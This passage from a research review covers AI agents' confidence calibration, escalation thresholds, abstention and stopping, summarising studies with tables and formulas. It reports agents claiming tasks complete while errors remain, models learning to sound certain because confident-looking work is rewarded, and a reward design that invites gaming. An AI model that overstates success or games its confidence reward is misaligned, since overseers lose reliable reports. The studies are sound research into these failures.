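More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. Overconfidence shrank steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the researchers found no such trend among the GPT or Llama models. They had to switch off hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before estimating whether it would succeed.

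The second experiment tested whether a model becomes less confident after failing. A model received nine offers of paid work in a row, each for one Python problem, and stated its chance of success on each. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The model could see earlier offers and results, and the researchers told it that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence. They built 512 such sequences from problems that all the original models had solved or all had failed, so that the true chance of success was 50%.

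After eight offers, every model still predicted, on average, that it would succeed more than half the time. Several, including the Claude Sonnet models, lowered their estimates somewhat, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. AUROC improved slightly for most models but fell for several smaller ones. Each model was told the outcomes only of contracts it had accepted, but a model that accepted nearly every contract would have been told that it failed about half the time.

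In the third experiment, ten model configurations attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software repairs. They included GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5. The prompt prioritized the quality of their confidence estimates over success at the task. All the models were overconfident. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning gave no better estimates than the others.

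The Sonnet models gathered some useful evidence at first. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which raised the AUROC. Their confidence rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising, so the gap between the two narrowed again. Several of these models were better at distinguishing their successes from their failures when the researchers asked them to reflect after submitting a solution.

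This seems to contradict the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed, but the set-ups differ. In their study, a separate agent read a partial record and was asked about signs of confusion. In Barkan and colleagues' study, the agent doing the work reported on itself after every tool call. The benchmarks and most of the models also differed, so it isn't possible to tell which difference reversed the trend.

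### Longer runs and a newer model

Lin and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, extend the comparison to four combinations of model and task. The gap in the table is the average stated chance of final success minus the actual success rate of the runs that reached that stage. "Late" means the last ten of 50 steps for ALFWorld, the simulated household, and the last few of at most six steps for HotpotQA.

| Model | Task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
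|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Two of the models started out too pessimistic, but all four ended up far too optimistic. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs that reach the last steps are mostly failures. An agent that never changed its estimate would also become overconfident for this reason. Llama's late gap of 0.83 means that its stated chance of success averaged at least 83% in runs that had nearly used up their steps.

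On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct answers than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 compared with 0.12. Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 estimates.

On ALFWorld, the number of steps already taken predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama. Llama's 0.29 is worse than chance, meaning that Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's forecasts ranked outcomes better than the step count did. Each use therefore needs its own check of whether the agent's confidence adds anything to the step count.

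ALFWorld's expert planner also made it possible to locate the first wrong step in each run. This step came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models' average confidence in their action at that step was above 0.84. The agents later recovered from the error in about 60% of cases, but they completed the task in only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama) of runs with an error, because repairs had used up too many of the allowed steps.

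Over all steps, though, confidence in individual actions was too low. Qwen's was 0.23 below the actual rate of correct steps early in the run and 0.31 below it late in the run, while its forecast of final success was far too high. An evaluator who checked only one of these signals would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Data analysis, where the outcome is harder to check

Unlike coding benchmarks, which have tests, data analysis often has no agreed right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether an agent can tell how stable its conclusion is. GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 published datasets, such as whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

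For each dataset, the agent ran 100 analyses with small changes that shouldn't alter the answer, such as renamed columns, irrelevant extra columns or a user who says in advance which answer they expect. It ran another 100 with the values in each column shuffled, which removes any real relationship between them. For six of the 11 datasets, the full set of runs didn't support a yes, although a single run could have answered yes for any of the 11.

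A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between this estimate and the share of actual runs that did so was 0.34 on the real data, where 1 means that the two orders are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. It was 0.18 on the shuffled data, so the self-assessment was less useful when the data contained only noise.

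Most of the supervisor's estimates lay between 30 and 70, which isn't the kind of overconfidence seen in coding. On average, about half of all runs score higher than a given run, so a supervisor that always said 50 would be right on average. But the supervisor couldn't recognise an unusually positive or negative analysis. The test also measures stability rather than truth, since an agent can reach the same wrong conclusion 100 times.

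None of these studies tested a model released since mid-2026. Newer models may be better calibrated, but the only clear trend in that direction is the improvement across the Claude family on short tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration.

### Correcting confidence with past outcomes

The simplest fix is to record how often an agent succeeded at each level of confidence and use that record to correct its future confidence estimates. Platt scaling does this with a curve of a fixed form. Isotonic regression, which Lin and colleagues used to remap forecasts, allows any curve that never decreases.

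Neither needs much data. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were enough to improve calibration in about three quarters of repeated trials, and 200 were enough in almost all of them. The ranking of the runs didn't improve, even with more labels.

Llama's results on ALFWorld show the limit of this correction. Its forecasts ranked runs in the wrong order, and a curve that never goes down cannot reverse a ranking. The best such curve was flat and replaced every forecast with 0.11, the success rate over all steps. This reduced the ECE from 0.65 to less than 0.001, but a forecast that is the same for every run cannot help decide which runs to stop. It also doesn't predict how many tasks the agent will complete. Llama completed 32% of its tasks, and the average over steps is lower because failing runs are long.

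### Using the whole trajectory

To improve the ranking as well, a correction needs more information than a single stated figure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take it from the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens throughout the run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, summarises each run in 48 numbers of four kinds:

- how the token probabilities change from one step to the next
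- how much they vary within a step
- their values in the first and last steps
- the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps and the length of the text

A logistic model turns these numbers into a probability of success. It uses the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling, but with 48 inputs instead of one, and its weights come from past runs with known outcomes. The researchers chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. In tests with 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the logistic model had lower average error than neural networks and varied less.

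The following results are for a version that drops the least useful inputs. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard questions from many fields.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trajectory method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trajectory method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
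| HLE | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Much of the improvement in ECE doesn't depend on the 48 inputs. On GPQA, the average token probability in the last step had an ECE of 0.42, and adjusting it with a single fitted number lowered this to 0.14. The trajectory method lowered ECE only a little further, to 0.10, but it also raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.71, which the simple adjustment couldn't do. On HLE, AUROC hardly rose, so the very low ECE there mainly reflects a correction of average confidence.

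The weights are specific to the kind of task. A model fitted on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than one fitted on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.07 against 0.08. On GPQA, however, its ECE was 0.30, three times that of a model fitted on GPQA. A correction can also keep its ranking ability on a new task and still give badly wrong probabilities. When a model fitted on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, was applied to HLE, it ranked the runs as well as a model fitted on HLE (both had an AUROC of 0.64), but its ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03.

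A version fitted on seven benchmarks together was better calibrated on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools, than one fitted on GAIA (ECE of 0.12 against 0.14), though its AUROC was lower (0.65 against 0.69). The method needs access to token probabilities. In these tests it judged complete runs, so it could flag a finished result for review but not stop a run halfway.

### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

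Instead of correcting the figures afterwards, developers can train the agent to state better ones. Hathidara did this by rewarding each stated confidence according to how the whole run ended. The reward for a confidence c and an outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) is 1 minus the squared error:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is the Brier score turned into a reward. Suppose that the true probability of success is p. With probability p the agent succeeds and loses (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − p it fails and loses c². The expected loss is

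p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

so the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The agent's choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and costs something otherwise. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some sensible-looking rewards do not make it best for the agent to state its true probability of success. If the penalty were the plain distance |c − Y| instead of its square, the expected loss at p = 0.35 would be 0.35 + 0.30c, so the agent would do best by stating c = 0. For any p above one half, it would do best by stating c = 1.

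Hathidara's live training gives equal weight to success and calibration, so an agent gains nothing by failing on purpose and predicting the failure. A certain failure, correctly predicted, earns the full calibration reward of 1 and nothing for success. An attempt with chance p of success, honestly reported, earns on average p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p², which is never less than 1.

In the live training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made six attempts at each ALFWorld task. Every step was labelled with the final outcome of its attempt, and the algorithm reinforced steps that did better than the average of the six. Training ran for 120 rounds of four tasks each. In all four versions, the reward also included a small term to stop the confidence figures from collapsing to 0 or 1 or bunching together. In one version this term favours figures near 0.5, which slightly shifts the confidence that earns the most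 reward. When the true chance of success is 0.20, that figure is about 0.29.

After training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did its tasks no worse. Some of this drop doesn't require the agent to predict which tasks it will succeed at. The untrained agent was far too confident on average, so lowering all its confidence estimates would have removed most of the error.

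Over the first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the version, which shows that the agent learned something more. A control agent, rewarded for the format of its stated confidence but not for its accuracy, gained 0.02, which could be chance. Hathidara trained each version only once, so the differences between the four may not be repeatable.

The agent mainly learned to recognise hard tasks. At its first step, before the environment had responded to any of its actions, it could already tell which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained much harder, although the agent showed early signs of this ability in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding how to assign tasks than for deciding when to abandon an attempt.

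### How much of the gain is run length

Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs, where it didn't act in the environment. The AUROC gains were larger in this setting, but a predictor using only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments.

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
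| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence with step and length effects removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

For the last row, Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that the step number and output length could predict and scored what was left. Before training, this remainder scored close to chance in every environment (0.48 to 0.53). Training therefore added information that a step counter doesn't provide, most clearly in WebShop. Since each recorded task had only one run, this test can't show whether the information was about the task or the attempt.

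The exact form of the confidence reward made little difference to how well confidence separated successes from failures. In WebShop, six different rewards gave AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals, compared with 0.56 without any reward for confidence. One of the six was the plain distance, which gives the wrong incentive for calibration but can still train an agent to rank likely successes above likely failures.

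### Why agents are overconfident

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers anchor on plausible work, so a patch that looks coherent distracts them from the difficulty of the task. The qutebrowser example and the slightly better ranking before the work both fit this explanation. But anchoring on a patch cannot explain most of the overconfidence, since the agents were just as overconfident before a patch existed. Gemini and Claude even gave higher average estimates before the work than after it. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by varying how plausible a patch looked while keeping its quality the same.

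The same researchers tested whether models favour their own work, using 25 tasks. On average, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches also succeeded more often in the main experiment. The estimates were too high in every combination, so a preference for one's own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

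A simpler possibility is that agents state roughly the same confidence however hard the task is. An average of 73% would be about right on an easier benchmark but is far too high where the agent solves 35% of tasks. The pessimistic early forecasts of the two Qwen models fit this idea, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident even though it answered 72% of its questions correctly. Showing a model its record is also not enough to correct its confidence, since the models in the contract experiment still gave estimates above 50% after repeated failures.

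The remaining explanation is that training rewards models for appearing successful. If human raters or automatic checks score confident-sounding work higher, a model may learn to sound certain whether or not it succeeded. This is plausible, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's alignment training affected the calibration of its stated confidence. Hathidara's results show that a different reward can change what an agent states, but they don't show where the original overconfidence came from. Finding out would require comparing versions of one model trained with and without such rewards on the same agent tasks, which none of these studies did.

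## How confidence does or does not govern action

An agent that estimates its chance of success accurately can still choose badly between acting and escalating, which means handing the decision to a person or another system. The right choice depends on the chance of success, how much harm an error would do, and how much time or money help would take.

### When escalation is worth its cost

Suppose a developer's review of a patch costs $20 and a broken patch costs $100 to put right. If the agent submits a patch that works with probability p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 100. If it asks for a review, the cost is 20 whatever p is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, write c_w for the cost of a wrong action and c_ℓ for the cost of human labour. Escalating is cheaper when

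c_ℓ < (1 − p) × c_w

which is the same as

p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w

With costs of 20 and 100, the threshold is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. At exactly 0.8, acting and escalating both cost 20.

The p in this rule is the true probability of success. An agent that states 0.9 but succeeds 60% of the time will act, because 0.9 is above the threshold. The expected cost of acting would be 10 if the stated probability were correct, but it is actually 40, twice the cost of a review.

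In the earlier example of 100 patches, the agent gave 60 a confidence of 0.9 and 40 a confidence of 0.6. In each group, 24 patches failed.

| Policy | Broken patches submitted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit every patch | 48 | 0 | $4,800 |
| Review only patches with stated confidence below 0.8 | 24 | 40 | $3,200 |
| Review every patch | 0 | 100 | $2,000 |

Acting on the agent's stated confidence is better than submitting every patch but worse than escalating every patch. If the stated figures matched the true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, both would fall below the 0.8 threshold and the agent would escalate every patch. But if a broken patch cost only $30, the threshold would be 0.33. The stated and true figures would all be above it, so the overconfidence would not affect the agent's decisions.

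DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the confidence figure, in either direction, raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it further. An agent that always overstates its chances by 0.3 behaves as if the threshold were 0.5 instead of 0.8. At these costs, overstating can be more expensive than understating, because an action that the agent should have escalated can waste up to $80, while a needless escalation wastes at most $20.

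The rule assumes that the helper is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies an agent that hands its work to a stronger model, which can also fail. If the helper succeeds with probability q, the agent should escalate at the end of its work when

p < q − c_ℓ / c_w

A helper that is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold in the example from 0.8 to 0.75, and one that is right 70% of the time lowers it to 0.5. Earlier in a run, the agent must also consider the cost of its remaining steps and what it might still learn by continuing. Shaikh assumes that q doesn't depend on what the agent has seen so far. That is optimistic, since a bug the agent can't fix is probably harder for the helper too.

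Shaikh also proves that the extra loss from using an estimated probability is limited by how badly calibrated the estimate is, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than improving the decision rule. This holds for a system programmed to apply the rule, but a language model that decides for itself when to escalate may apply a different threshold or none at all.

### Each model has its own threshold

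DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models use in practice. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model saw its answer and chose either to implement it or to escalate it to a human.

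The researchers gave each model its chance of being right, so that they could measure its threshold separately from its own estimate of that chance. For example, a prompt might include the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers recorded how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line to the results. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% escalation. The last column, calculated from the escalation rule, shows how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation for that threshold to be right.

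| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold above 100% would escalate most decisions even if it were certain to be right. These thresholds are extrapolations, and the line fits some models only roughly because their escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

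None of the prompts behind these figures specified how bad a mistake would be, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts far more readily, and it could not have predicted this from the models' size or family. The larger model had the higher threshold in the Qwen family but the lower one in the GPT-5 family.

The researchers also estimated how accurate each model believed itself to be. They left out the accuracy figure, measured how often the model escalated, and found which figure had previously produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method infers belief from behaviour, so it works only if leaving out the figure doesn't change the model's threshold for escalating.

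Confidence and caution were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97%, the highest of any model, and still escalated heavily. GPT-5-mini estimated its average accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, although its estimates were off by as much as 38 points on individual conditions. Yet it had the lowest escalation threshold of any model.

Good calibration alone therefore doesn't lead to good decisions. With costs of $20 and $100, a perfectly calibrated agent with a threshold of 53% would submit a patch that it correctly gives a 60% chance of working. The expected cost is $40, the same as for the agent that wrongly states 0.9.

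### Changing the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often the models made the choice the rule prescribes.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
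| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it also made Qwen escalate less, so its decisions didn't improve.

The largest improvement came from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of tests, including on the film ratings, which were not in the training examples.

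The model had learned to do the calculation but not to estimate its own accuracy. When the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly with it. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. An agent fixing a login bug rarely receives a reliable accuracy figure from outside, so it would still depend on its own estimate.

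### A data panel that changes the action

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested twelve models on questions whose answers nobody can know in advance, such as whether a share will close higher in ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. Aggarwal told them in the prompt that the search tool couldn't return future events, so the paper treats declining as the correct choice and calls any decision to answer a commitment.

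On 40 cases, balanced between rises and falls, the models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question. Adding two recent prices raised this rate to 14.8%, and a full panel of the technical indicators that traders use raised it to 54.0%. When the panel came from a different asset, the rate fell to 3.5%.

The panel might have contained some useful information, so Aggarwal ran another experiment with false data. For each of 24 combinations of asset and date, the panel showed the same asset's numbers from another date. These numbers looked plausible but carried no current information.

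| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Short panel with price, weekly change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel with six false indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every number false | 36.8% |

The entirely false panel had about the same effect as the real one, with a difference of −0.8 percentage points (90% interval −4.5 to 2.7). The short panel contained some data, although Aggarwal sometimes describes it as no panel at all, so the effect of going from nothing to a full panel may be larger than this experiment shows. In a further test on cryptocurrencies with seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

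The models' stated probabilities changed much less than their actions. On the original 40 cases, the average distance of a stated probability from 50% grew from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel. A typical forecast went from about 55% to about 58%, while commitment rose by 48 points.

Under the response format, models gave a probability only if they chose to answer, which happened in about 31 of 480 decisions on the bare question. The average probability on the bare question may therefore describe different models and cases from the average with the full panel, which weakens the comparison.

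Aggarwal's definition of commitment is also broad enough to include a forecast of 52%. If we count only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%, commitment with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the models' answers were therefore hedged, which is a milder fault than a confident prediction. The forecasts still scored worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

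The models could read the panels. When Aggarwal asked questions that the data answered, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they were nearly always correct. They could also recognise an unpredictable question when asked to classify it before acting. With the full panel, they called it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, they then committed in only 4 of 910 such cases (0.4%).

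With the full panel, an instruction to classify the question lowered overall commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%, so the content of the instruction mattered. Aggarwal concludes that the models can already judge correctly but don't use that judgment before acting. The instruction may instead suggest the right answer. In pilot runs, just mentioning that 50 means a coin flip suppressed the effect.

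The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the experiment with false data, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the real one and 71% with six false indicators. Four models never committed, although most of the output from one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, was unreadable and counted as not committing. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma nearly always committed, whatever data they were given. Results also varied within a single model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the real panels in this experiment but on none of the fullest panels in another set of questions.

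That other set covered cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, and in all three, commitment rose with the amount of data. The weather result is the least reliable because its panel included a rain forecast that may have some skill ten days ahead, so a model that repeated the forecast may have behaved sensibly. Aggarwal also had no outcomes for the sports and weather questions. The paper is a single-author preprint, and other researchers have not yet repeated the experiments.

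Aggarwal removed the effect in a small model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, by fine-tuning it on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model then committed on none of the original 40 cases at any level of data and still answered questions that the panel could settle. But when a new response format did not allow reasoning, the trained models often called the search tool instead of declining, and their accuracy on answerable questions dropped to between 46% and 78%.

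### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Other experiments suggest that models do act on their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, and separately asked it to rate its confidence in words. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.

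GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. The confidence recorded beforehand predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

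A correlation like this could arise if something else influenced both confidence and abstention. The researchers therefore used activation steering to change the internal state of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

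Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into action. The 67% is hard to interpret because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option. A model that picks the most probable option will almost by definition abstain more when abstention becomes more probable. The steering pattern has a similar problem, because the researchers selected its examples partly by how improbable abstention was. The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but it is less clear that this state is purely confidence in the answer.

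They also told the models to answer only above a given confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o followed the thresholds only loosely. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at an instructed threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction and needed a reworded one.

### How both findings can hold

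Kumaran and colleagues compared questions that were easy and hard for the model under the same prompt, so its confidence varied, and its actions varied with it. Aggarwal kept the question the same and changed the rest of the prompt. A model can use its confidence to choose which questions to answer while the prompt changes how confident it must be to answer.

The size of the effects fits this explanation. If the slope measured for GPT-4o applied to Aggarwal's models, a 3-point rise in confidence would increase the share of answers by about 4 points. The panel increased that share by 48 points, so most of the increase would have to come from something other than the stated probability, such as a lower threshold. The comparison is rough because the models and the measures of confidence differ.

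The results may also differ because the studies measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities and internal activations, while Aggarwal used the number that the model wrote next to its decision. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, confidence stated in words and confidence from token probabilities correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. Aggarwal's panel might have raised an internal form of confidence that the written number didn't reflect. Testing this would require recording the internal signals while the panel changes, which neither study did.

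Even a model that reliably acts on confidence may act on the wrong questions. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" near the end of a model's reasoning. The model then continued and chose whether to answer by itself or call a tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so the sentence must have caused any consistent difference in that choice.

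Across nine open models and two sets of questions, tool calls were typically 21 percentage points more common after the sentence of doubt. In larger models accessed through commercial services, the increase was 53 to 70 points. A change in decision was right if the model switched to calling the tool on a question it couldn't answer alone, or to answering without the tool on a question it could. But typically only 42% of changes were right, 2 points more than if the same number had fallen on questions at random.

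The inserted sentences contained no true information about the model's ability, so unsurprisingly they didn't improve its choices. They do show that expressions of confidence can influence an agent's actions even when they aren't based on knowledge. If an agent's own doubts are as uninformative as those in the software repairs described earlier, acting on them more consistently won't help much.

### Quitting as a safety behaviour

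Sometimes the best action is to stop and explain why. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents quit when a task becomes risky. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The benchmark's 144 scenarios contain harmless requests that leave out an important detail. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

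The researchers ran 12 model configurations with three prompts. The ordinary prompt didn't mention quitting, and another allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted. The most detailed one required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless a safe action remained. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the detailed one for six of the models.

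| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open configurations gained about 0.15 in safety and became very slightly more helpful, but most seldom quit. The small average loss in helpfulness therefore combines models that became less helpful with models that barely followed the instruction.

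Some of the safety gain is automatic, because an agent that makes no risky tool call gets the full 3 points. An agent that quit every task immediately would have a perfect safety score. The helpfulness score is a better test of whether agents quit at the right moments, but most models scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so their scores could not fall much. ToolEmu also contains no ordinary, fully specified tasks on which quitting would be a mistake. A developer who added these instructions to a coding agent would need to measure how often it abandoned work it could have finished.

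Bonagiri and colleagues treat quitting as a sign of uncertainty, but they didn't measure the agents' confidence. Their results show that explicit instructions can change when an agent acts, but not that the agents became more uncertain or judged their chances better. In the paper's Bitcoin example, both agents notice that the note is ambiguous. The agent with mere permission to quit sends the money anyway, while the agent with detailed instructions asks the user which address is right.

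## When an agent should stop, and why it stops too early

An agent should stop when no way of continuing would be worth more than submitting its current result, after accounting for the time and other resources the extra work would use. Current coding agents often stop and report a task as complete when their work still contains errors and they have used less than half of their time. Overconfidence can cause this, but so can poor testing, a misread request or the way the agent was trained.

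### The value of continuing

Give a successful task a value of 1, and let p be the probability that the current result is correct. Let c be the cost of the next step in the same units. If the agent makes every later choice well, the value of its position is

V = max{ p, E[V′] − c }

where V′ is the value after the next step and E averages over what that step might reveal. The agent should submit when p is at least E[V′] − c. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem and the formula a Bellman equation.

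Suppose the login fix works with probability 0.60. Writing a test that reproduces the error, and repairing whatever it exposes, would raise this to 0.70 but reduce the payoff by 0.05 of the task's value. Continuing is therefore worth 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, compared with 0.60 for submitting now, so the agent should continue. If another round of testing would then raise the probability only to 0.73, with the same reduction, the agent should submit, because 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68 is less than 0.70.

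A step can be worth taking even if it doesn't raise the average chance of success by itself. In the earlier library example, looking up the version reveals whether the fix has a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of working, but the average stays at 0.5. Suppose the agent can then adapt the fix if the version is old, which raises its chance from 0.1 to 0.9. With penalties of 0.01 for the lookup and 0.05 for the adaptation, continuing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.865. An agent that considered only the lookup's immediate effect would submit the fix without it, which is worth 0.5.

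### Pandora's box

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model can make such choices in a version of the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman studied in 1979. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of containing it. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, or commit to a box and end the game.

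Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Committing to the likelier box has an expected value of 0.7. Checking one box first shows where the prize is but multiplies its value by γ, so checking is worth γ. The agent should check if γ is 0.8 and commit if γ is 0.6.

Ding and colleagues state the same rule for any number of boxes: commit if the best box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise check it. This can be wrong with three boxes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ is 0.6, so an agent following the rule checks the first box. Half the time it finds the prize there, and the reward is 0.6. Otherwise two equally likely boxes remain, and the best choice is to check again, for a reward of 0.6² = 0.36. The average is 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from committing immediately. The comparison has to include every step that may follow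 the first check, because that check may not locate the prize.

The researchers ran 100 games with three boxes on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They varied whether the model saw the probabilities and whether it could reason before acting.

| What the model had | Games played like the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
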